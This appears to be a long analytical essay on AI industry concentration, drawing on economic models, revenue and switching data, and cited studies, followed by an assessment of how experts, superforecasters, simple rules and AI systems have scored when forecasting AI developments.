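With a fixed cost of $1 billion and total spending of $25 billion, the market has room for five firms. If spending grows to $100 billion, it has room for ten. This relationship fits a product like salt, where the fixed cost is a plant and few people pay extra for a better brand.

In many industries, though, firms choose how much to spend on making customers prefer their product. Sutton studied advertising in 20 food and drink industries across six countries, and the equivalent in AI is spending on training. A better product earns more in a bigger market, so every firm spends more on improving its own. If each lab raises its training budget from $1 billion to $4 billion while the market grows from $25 billion to $100 billion, the market still has room for only five labs.

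The number of firms then depends on how expensive quality is. If raising quality by 1% raises the fixed cost by *γ*%, the model settles at

(*N* − 1)²/*N* = *γ*/2

and the size of the market has dropped out. According to Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power (one order of magnitude is a factor of ten). If doubling quality takes 10 times the spending, the formula gives 3.4 firms. A factor of 100 gives 5.1, and a factor of 1,000 gives 6.8. When quality is hard to buy, there is room for more firms, because none of them gains much by outspending the others.

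These counts are too rough to use as forecasts because the model assumes that customers will pay twice as much for twice the quality, and nobody knows how benchmark scores translate into willingness to pay. The model is more useful for showing that even very fast growth in AI spending does not guarantee that more labs will be able to compete for the lead.

### What the forecasters predicted

The legal scholar Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, concluded that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are especially high and network effects especially strong. The paper proposes public regulation like that imposed on railways and telephone companies. As stated, the monopoly claim has no threshold or date, so forecasters can't give it a Brier score.

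In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, to tend towards natural monopoly, with one producer or a few. They expected intense competition behind the frontier. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, but they didn't think such sums would long deter other companies from building models as good as those of the time. They saw the cost of building much better models as the real barrier.

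They also expected OpenAI's early start to help it, as long as it kept spending on products, marketing and distribution. They relied on research finding that first movers keep their lead more easily when technology changes slowly, and they suspected that much of the recent progress came from turning models into products, an assumption that has not held up well.

Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra described a very different market. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. The top models were so close that OpenAI's best had a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

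They still forecast concentration, but at a later date. Many digital platforms had also gone through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or two survivors began to earn monopoly profits. In their account, whether AI follows the same path depends on whether the cost of a frontier model grows faster than the market. If it does, the market can support fewer labs. They said it was unclear which would grow faster.

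This forecast is more honest than the first but harder to test. Although it identifies the variable that decides the outcome, it gives no date for the shakeout, so a year of fierce competition would not be evidence against it.

### The case for many rivals

In May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a Google researcher's leaked internal memo under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). A moat is business slang for an advantage that rivals can't copy. Patel and Ahmad noted that the memo was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

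The memo responded to the leak of Meta's LLaMA model that March. Within weeks, outsiders had adapted the model to run on a laptop and trained improved versions for a few hundred dollars by adjusting a small part of it instead of retraining the whole. The memo concluded that Google and OpenAI were losing to open-source developers, that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that open models would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed course.

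Some of the memo's evidence was weak. It cited a test in which users preferred the free model or had no preference more than half the time, which counts every tie as a success for the free model. Vicuna, another cheap model, was trained on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online, so its $300 training bill left out the cost of building ChatGPT.

Goldstein and Salib make a more careful version of the argument. They accept that the best model in the world is enormously expensive, but claim that one just as good six months later is cheap. The cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months, by an estimate they cite. Combining this with the growth of training spending, which Korinek and Vipra put at about threefold a year, gives a rough price for following. A lab that stays *L* years behind the frontier pays

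1 / (3.09 × 2^1.5)^*L* = 1 / 8.74^*L*

of what the leader is currently spending on a training run. That is 11% for a lab a year behind, 34% for one six months behind and 58% for one three months behind. The follower's bill still triples every year, since it is a fixed fraction of the leader's. Following therefore makes room for more labs without stopping the race between costs and the market. The calculation leaves out research and staff, and a lab that trains on a leader's answers, as Vicuna did, may pay much less.

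Goldstein and Salib also think user data matters less than it used to. Labs now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in artificial environments and learns from the attempts that succeed. Engineers build those environments, so a lab doesn't need a billion users to have good ones.

Goldstein and Salib put OpenAI's training cost for GPT-5 at around $1 billion, against perhaps $5 billion to answer users' requests and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. A second firm could match one model at a fairly small cost, but it would have to keep training new ones, because a lab that stops at one model loses its place within months. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Goldstein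 and Salib attribute such losses mostly to spending on research, development and growth, which is the fixed cost in Sutton's model.

### When running a model becomes the main expense

These arguments all depend on models being cheap to run. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, labs have also improved answers by letting models compute for longer on each request. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that this changes the economics. When each extra customer costs little to serve, companies have reason to set low prices and sign up as many customers as possible, which tends to leave only a few companies. If most of the growth in computing goes into answering requests instead of training, smaller firms may have more room to compete.

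In the earlier example with $1 billion of training, suppose running the model costs $200 per user instead of $20. The lab with 100 million users still pays $9 more per user than the lab with a billion, but that $9 is now less than 5% of the larger lab's cost per user, down from 43%.

France's competition authority reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend. Its July 2026 opinion cites an estimate that coordinating an AI agent's multi-step task cost $1.20 in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single response in 2023. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the authority lists these recurring costs among the reasons that new companies struggle to expand, even though they can easily build an agent.

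Which view is right depends on whether small labs can rent computing power at roughly the price large ones pay. If they can, Ord's argument holds. If Google runs its models on its own chips for much less than a start-up pays a cloud company, heavier use makes the start-up's disadvantage worse. Ord adds two complications. Open-weight models become less attractive when their users must pay for long computations. Labs may also use the extra computing to produce training material for the next model, which would make that computing a fixed cost again.

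### What has happened to models and their customers

Competition between models has been stronger than the 2023 forecasts implied. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from 2 to 8, and the OECD found that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Turnover among the leaders is better evidence of competition than falling prices, because improvements in chips and software could also have lowered prices. Goldstein and Salib count four labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) that could each claim the world's best model at some point in two or three years.

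If training costs still triple every year, revenue at the two largest independent labs has also at least kept pace so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and that Anthropic's grew faster. It is less clear that smaller labs' revenue has kept pace.

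The memo's author expected free models to close the gap, and they have come close. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites Stanford University's *AI Index 2025 Annual Report*, which found that the performance gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks in a single year. Goldstein and Salib estimate the lag at about six months. By the formula above, a lab that far behind would pay about a third as much as the leader for a training run. The forecast depends on whether the followers are spending heavily, in which case they may run out of money, or have found cheaper methods that others can copy.

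Fewer customers have moved to free models than the memo's author expected. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, closed models handled 80% of the volume at about six times the average price of open ones, according to a study that Küsters and Kullas describe. Developers often chose the closed model even when an open one was cheaper and better. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's requests, but these results are hard to reconcile with the memo's claim that "people will not pay". The memo's author was right that rivals could copy the technology, but underestimated the importance of brands, habit and the convenience of a finished product.

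The best evidence on consumers comes from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), which tracks payments for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the anonymised bank card transactions of 174 million American consumers up to April 2026. Only 2.9% paid for any of them. Between 20 and 45% of a provider's customers were still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscription products. At a constant rate, that means losing between 6 and 13% of customers every month. Customers switched more around major model releases, and fewer people paid for two services at once as the services grew more alike.

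Egan and colleagues then estimated a model of demand and found that people differ a lot in how much they want AI at all, but have much weaker preferences between providers. People also increasingly treat the services as substitutes. The researchers conclude that providers will have little power over prices unless one becomes clearly better than the rest.

That condition matters because customers who leave easily make it hard for a mediocre leader to keep its lead, but they would also move quickly to a lab that got well ahead. Low switching costs are therefore evidence against lock-in, but a single lab could still dominate. In the same data, about 2.4% of consumers paid for ChatGPT, which was about 83% of the people who paid for any of the four services, despite the poor retention.

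The card data also leave out free users, whose choice may depend more on their phone's default assistant than on quality, and business customers, who provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Some of the people who cancelled may have gone back to a free version rather than switched to a rival.

Measured by users, the market is still concentrated. France's Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the market for AI agents. The authority took this figure from Sensor Tower, whose May 2026 shares for the three add up to 84.4%, so it is not independent evidence for the shares reported earlier. The authority attributes this concentration to large platforms building their own assistants into software that people already use, such as Copilot in Microsoft's office programs, Gemini in Android and Meta AI in WhatsApp.

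### A forecast that its authors checked

Forecasters rarely check how accurate their forecasts of industry structure were. Anselm Küsters and Matthias Kullas, of the think tank Centres for European Policy Network, assessed competition in each layer of the AI industry in March 2024 and reviewed that assessment in January 2026.

| Layer | March 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No immediate problem, but exclusive licences need watching | Concern somewhat higher |
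| Computing power | The most worrying layer | Accurate, and in some respects worse |
| Models | Winner takes most, with OpenAI far ahead | Much more competitive than expected |
| Applications | Big firms will favour their own products and build app stores | Concern higher |

To their credit, Küsters and Kullas say plainly that they were wrong to expect OpenAI's dominance largely to persist. By early 2026 they counted Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek among its serious competitors. The table is still a weak test, since they graded their own forecasts and had given no probabilities. Their forecast about applications came true in October 2025, when OpenAI put other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, but nobody has yet shown whether this gives OpenAI the power of an app-store owner.

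Küsters and Kullas forecast that the 2024 leaders in AI chips and models would stay ahead. They were right about Nvidia, which they say holds 80 to 92% of the AI chip market, depending on the segment, but wrong about OpenAI. A rival to Nvidia needs scarce manufacturing capacity and has to persuade developers to rewrite programs built on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A rival to OpenAI needs one good training run, which gets cheaper every month, and OpenAI's customers can switch in an afternoon. Forecasting no change therefore worked better for chips, where entry takes years, than for models, where it takes months.

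There is also reason for caution about the chip layer, since Google's own chips have begun to attract outside interest. In cloud computing, Küsters and Kullas put the combined share of the three largest companies at 63% in the second quarter of 2025, while the OECD's figure for 2023 was 74%. The difference may reflect a real decline or only a different definition of the market, and a forecaster would want to find out which before projecting a further decline.

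Küsters and Kullas now warn that the cost of the next generation of models could concentrate the market for AI models again. Korinek and Vipra made the same argument in 2024. The warning may be right, but forecasters have postponed the expected shakeout twice, and a third postponement without a date should carry less weight.

### A few firms, or the same firm?

"OpenAI will dominate AI" combines two forecasts, that a few firms will hold most of the market and that the current leader will stay ahead. High fixed costs are a reason to expect concentration, but they have almost no bearing on which firm leads, because even in a market with room for only three labs, the labs or their ranking could change.

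Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. In the first quarter Anthropic had revenue of $4.73 billion, according to documents reported by Fortune (2026), and OpenAI had about $5.7 billion, calculated from its 18% growth between the two quarters. If these two companies were the whole market, concentration would have hardly changed despite the new leader, with the HHI rising from about 5,050 to about 5,360.

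Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently, but this is unlikely to explain why Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue. An adjustment would have to remove 42% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue for OpenAI to lead again.

The research group Epoch AI had foreseen that Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's by extrapolating both companies' growth rates. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold, so the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's was growing 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, a company overtakes one twice its size in under eight months, and the projected revenues became equal in mid-2026. Vipra and Korinek's model of fixed costs had no variable that could have produced this result, and their argument about first movers implied that OpenAI would lead.

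OpenAI's growth has since recovered. Its annualised revenue rose 35% within the third quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 in July, according to a Financial Times report that Willison (2026) summarised on his weblog. Ramp's data on business spending, which had put Anthropic ahead in April, also showed OpenAI regaining ground. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, still less than Anthropic's in the second quarter. ChatGPT never lost its lead in number of users. Which firm leads therefore depends on the measure, but all of these measures give much the same answer on whether a few firms hold most of the market.

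Treating market concentration and market leadership as one forecast also reduces accuracy. Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.8 that three firms will hold more than 75% of users in May 2028, and 0.6 that ChatGPT will then be first. If she treats these as independent, the chance that both are true is 0.48. If she is asked whether "OpenAI will dominate" and answers 0.8 because concentration seems so likely, she worsens her expected Brier score by (0.8 − 0.48)², or about 0.10. The gap grows over longer periods. If a leader has a 30% chance of losing first place each year, the chance that it leads without a break for five years is only 17%, even if the market stays highly concentrated.

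Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop that could bring the two forecasts together. A lab uses its best model to speed up its own research, so it builds the next model sooner than its rivals do. If progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the lead widens with every generation, and the market ends up with one firm that stays ahead permanently. Labs already use their models heavily for programming, so the loop exists in some form. If it outweighs copying by rivals, developers should start to hold their place among the best offers for years instead of months, and the open-weight lag should grow well beyond six months. A forecaster can check both figures every quarter, long before market shares settle.

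## How experts, generalists and simple rules have scored on AI

A cost model can identify what determines the number of AI labs, such as whether training costs grow faster than the market, without settling how many there will be. Forecasters then usually turn to the judgement of a specialist, a skilled generalist or, increasingly, an AI system. All three have now been scored on questions about AI or current events, as have simple rules such as predicting that the next value will equal the latest one.

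### When to trust an expert

Kahneman studied how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people who often judge well in seconds, such as fire commanders. When they compared their views, they disagreed less than they had expected. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert can observe is a reliable guide to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could pick out infants with dangerous infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but have no reliable signs to learn from, because a share's price already reflects any useful public information.

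An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people are bad at telling their sound intuitions from their unsound ones. Experts also tend to be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced. Someone who trains AI models learns within weeks whether a training run worked, but gets almost no feedback on their judgments about market structure. No five-year forecast made since ChatGPT's launch has come due.

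The best-known evidence on long-range forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. Collins writes in *Expert Political judgment* that the project ran for almost 20 years, and that participants typically divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Kahneman and Klein add that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers on long-term political questions. They attribute this more to the task, which they consider impossible, than to the experts.

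Retellings of Tetlock's study have also been a little unfair to experts. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that hard questions with only three answers make random guessing look good, and that a group of Berkeley undergraduates did terribly. He thinks the fair comparison is with simple extrapolation, which also beat the experts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts were anonymous and had no prize to compete for, so the study measured their ordinary performance rather than their best.

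Tetlock's next project supplied the missing incentives. In a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013, forecasters answered more than 200 questions on matters such as oil prices and changes of leader. Tetlock's team put the top 2% of its forecasters each year into elite groups, the original superforecasters. Their scores did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. This is good evidence that generalists can learn to forecast when questions resolve quickly enough to give them useful feedback, but weaker evidence that they beat specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of that claim, first credited superforecasters, but later changed its wording to credit the project's best method of combining forecasts.

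A structural break can remove both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions at once. In the earlier market entry example, an analyst with years of experience knows that entry usually falls after a quarter with 14 entrants. Once the average has moved from 10 to 20, entry usually rises after such a quarter, and all her practice was with the old process. She can learn the new pattern if it lasts, but if breaks come every two or three years and her forecasts take five years to resolve, she never gets useful feedback.

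Some expertise is still useful when historical comparisons stop working. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to notice that a case fits no familiar pattern as a mark of real skill, so a good analyst may be among the first to see that something has changed, though she may have no idea what follows from it. Statistical rules are also vulnerable to such changes, since Kahneman and Klein recommend them only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete.

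### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

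Four of the outcomes concerned AI capability. Three were scores on standard tests, and the fourth was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

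| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Both scores are very poor, but the experts' is clearly better. The four outcomes are nearly one piece of evidence, though, because they all came from language models improving faster than people expected, and a forecaster who underestimated that improvement was bound to miss all four.

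The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts better on AI and worse on climate, so it is hard to know how much of their better AI score reflects knowledge of AI.

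Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate were 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. Subject knowledge and a record of good forecasts both seem to have helped a great deal, and by about the same amount.

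The typical member of each group failed to beat two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The rules' good record therefore depends partly on which questions the organisers chose. On the AI tests, a forecast of no change would have done worse than either group, since the scores rose by more than both expected.

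Medians did much better than individuals. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. A median cancels the errors that forecasters make in different directions, but has no effect on an error they all share, which was the problem with AI. (How to combine forecasts is a subject for a later section.)

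In the tournament, the correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100 was close to zero for every risk. The short-run scores therefore don't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication on AI progress, asked its readers to forecast a set of numbers for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, and half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, published the medians. The last column of the table below divides the change the median respondent forecast by the actual change, so 1 is exactly right and a lower number is an underestimate.

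| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
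| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | about 7 |

The forecasts of test scores were close, except on Cybench, where some respondents expected labs to be reluctant to report high scores. This accuracy is impressive given how far the scores moved, but later respondents had an easier job. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, which made two of the starting scores out of date. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well as the others.

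The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. It matters most for market structure, because revenue determines how many labs can pay for the next model. Part of the error came from the question, which gave respondents a current total of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's figure for August 2024. Epoch AI's reconstruction for the end of that year is $6.4 billion, of which OpenAI had $5.5 billion and Anthropic $0.9 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of about 3.4 times, which from the correct starting point gives $21.8 billion, still too low. The stale figure therefore explains about 40% of the miss in dollars.

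The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their forecasts had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. The table shows the results of applying that rule and others to the corrected figure.

| Rule | Forecast for end of 2025 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Next equals latest" | $6.4bn | $24.0bn |
| Doubling | $12.8bn | $17.6bn |
| Tripling | $19.2bn | $11.2bn |
| The median respondent's growth rate | $21.8bn | $8.6bn |
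| Outcome (growth of about 4.8 times) | $30.4bn | – |

The no-change rule, which was very hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, was the worst of them. It suits quantities that fluctuate around a stable level, which a young company's revenue does not.

Forecasting the total also obscured the difference in growth between companies. When a much smaller company grows much faster than a larger one, the growth of the total speeds up as the smaller one becomes a larger part of it. Epoch AI's later growth rates, about 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and ten times for Anthropic, give $18.7 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic, or $27.7 billion in total. Those rates almost certainly draw on 2025 data, so the calculation explains the miss but doesn't show that anyone could have avoided it. It does suggest forecasting each lab separately, which a forecast of market shares requires anyway.

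Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made the same mistake. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion. She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, but concluded that this made no difference because she had just multiplied the figure given in the survey. Her third-place finish despite this miss shows that a high ranking across mixed questions is weak evidence of skill on any one of them.

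Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI's revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and Anthropic's $11.6 billion in the second already annualise to about $86 billion without xAI. Anthropic's revenue had more than doubled in a single quarter, so the total will probably end up above her median but well inside her range.

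On public opinion, the respondents erred in the other direction. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Epoch AI notes that people may have picked a round number without much thought. The low starting share also makes an error of 1.4 percentage points look worse when the table expresses it as a ratio. Still, the overestimate by people immersed in AI is a reason for caution about forecasts of regulation that assume voters will soon be alarmed.

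### A scorecard with home-made grades

The annual State of AI Report (2026), which is unrelated to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026*, is one of the few publications on the AI industry that check their old predictions. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, which is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half.

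A hit rate is hard to judge without probabilities. Most of the predictions concern unusual events, and someone who was right 48% of the time about events with a one-in-ten chance would be an extraordinary forecaster. The editors make this point themselves, but they don't publish a probability or base rate for each prediction, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or tell which predictions were risky. One of the correct predictions was that no self-driving car company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019, when the most any of them drove was 1.45 million.

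In July 2026 the editors broke down the 59 predictions they had graded by then.

| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry (adoption, products, company behaviour) | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

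The editors conclude that they are better at predicting what AI companies will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year. That is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Counting the one partly correct investment call as a hit would raise the investment score from 38% to 50%. With the uniform prior used for reference classes, the estimated hit rate is 71% for the ten industry calls and 42% for the four investment calls. The standard deviation of that 29-point difference is about 22 points, so chance could easily have produced it.

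The individual predictions are more useful than the averages. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all of them with the reason for each grade. Two correct predictions about market structure were that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm and that challengers would not weaken Nvidia's position. Several that failed depended on a deal or a closure, including predictions that a large company would buy one of five named chip start-ups, that a prominent chip start-up would shut or sell cheaply, and that American and Chinese companies would spend more than $5 billion on European machine-learning firms. Predictions that a strong position would last did better than predictions of a transaction within twelve months.

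The editors say that their misses are usually about timing. In 2021 they predicted that Anthropic would become a third major centre of research on general AI within a year, and in 2022 they graded this a miss ("Not yet"). Few people would now dispute that it is one. An investor could have profited from the early call, but a forecast that misses its deadline still has to count as wrong, because otherwise any miss could be excused as early.

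The editors also grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partial grades. They graded 5 of the 10 latest predictions partial, against 8 of the previous 59. They promise never to change a prediction's wording, but they note in their own list that the 2024 edition broadened one. The original said that a large AI company would acquire a firm making chips for running models, and the new version said "acquires or builds". They graded it a hit, and their explanation doesn't mention an acquisition. One generous grade barely changes the overall result for 69 predictions, but it would matter a good deal in a category of four.

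### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a newer project in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same AI scientists, economists, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Most of the questions have distant deadlines, so for now the surveys are more useful for learning what experts believe than for judging their accuracy.

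The questions closest to industry structure come from a survey in November and December 2025, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million in late 2025 to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. Growth to 2030 would be about 7% a year, which is modest for an industry whose leading labs had just increased their revenue nearly fivefold. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, a forecast that can be checked at the end of December.

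The panel also forecast when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave an even chance of this by the end of 2032, the superforecasters by 2033 and the public by 2031. All three groups put the chance by the end of 2027 at 5%. If such companies became common, counting firms or employees would no longer be a good way to measure an industry, so this question may be important for later forecasts of market structure.

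AI has already reached two technical milestones sooner than the panel expected. In the same survey, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that the best models had previously solved one each, so the jump amounts to four problems. The earlier white paper reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over fifteen years. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list.

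These two misses were in the same direction as those of 2022. The institute also found that when experts and superforecasters on the panel disagree, the experts usually expect more progress. A forecaster could therefore reasonably lean towards the experts on AI capability, but not on the number of firms, where none of these groups has a record yet.

### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can also ask an AI system, which costs far less than a panel and can update its forecasts as often as needed. In 2024 the institute launched ForecastBench, a test of how well AI models predict real events. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported that the models were significantly less accurate than the median superforecaster. A year later people still disagreed about how long this gap would last. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict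 the future?*, cite the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. The institute's own straight-line projection was that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

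Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected within days. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters answered once, largely alone and without the discussion and updating that normally improve their work. It also complains that entrants could copy the market's price, which they could see for the half of ForecastBench's questions that come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

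Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well pure copying would score. ForecastBench converts Brier scores, after an adjustment for difficulty, into an index on which higher is better:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Answering 50% to every question scores 50, and submitting the market price from the prompt scores about 70.9. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying the price. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better.

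Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest. Each beat the market price when tested alone, and Dominus thinks testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as the yardstick in 2024, but it is weaker for Cassi, which drew attention because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard. Copying the market price doesn't explain Cassi's whole score, though it may explain much of the scores of lower-ranked entries. Dominus adds that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecast would often be close to it too. The superforecasters had also seen the prices.

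A cleaner test hides the human answers and uses new questions. Metaculus, a forecasting site, did this between January and April 2026, with ten of its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. Some were about the AI industry, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* scores the two teams by comparing the probabilities they gave to what happened:

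score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team averaged −20, meaning it gave the eventual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 it averaged −1.25, a gap of about 1%, which chance could easily explain. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. These results and those from ForecastBench are strong evidence that AI teams are now close to expert human teams on questions that resolve within a few months.

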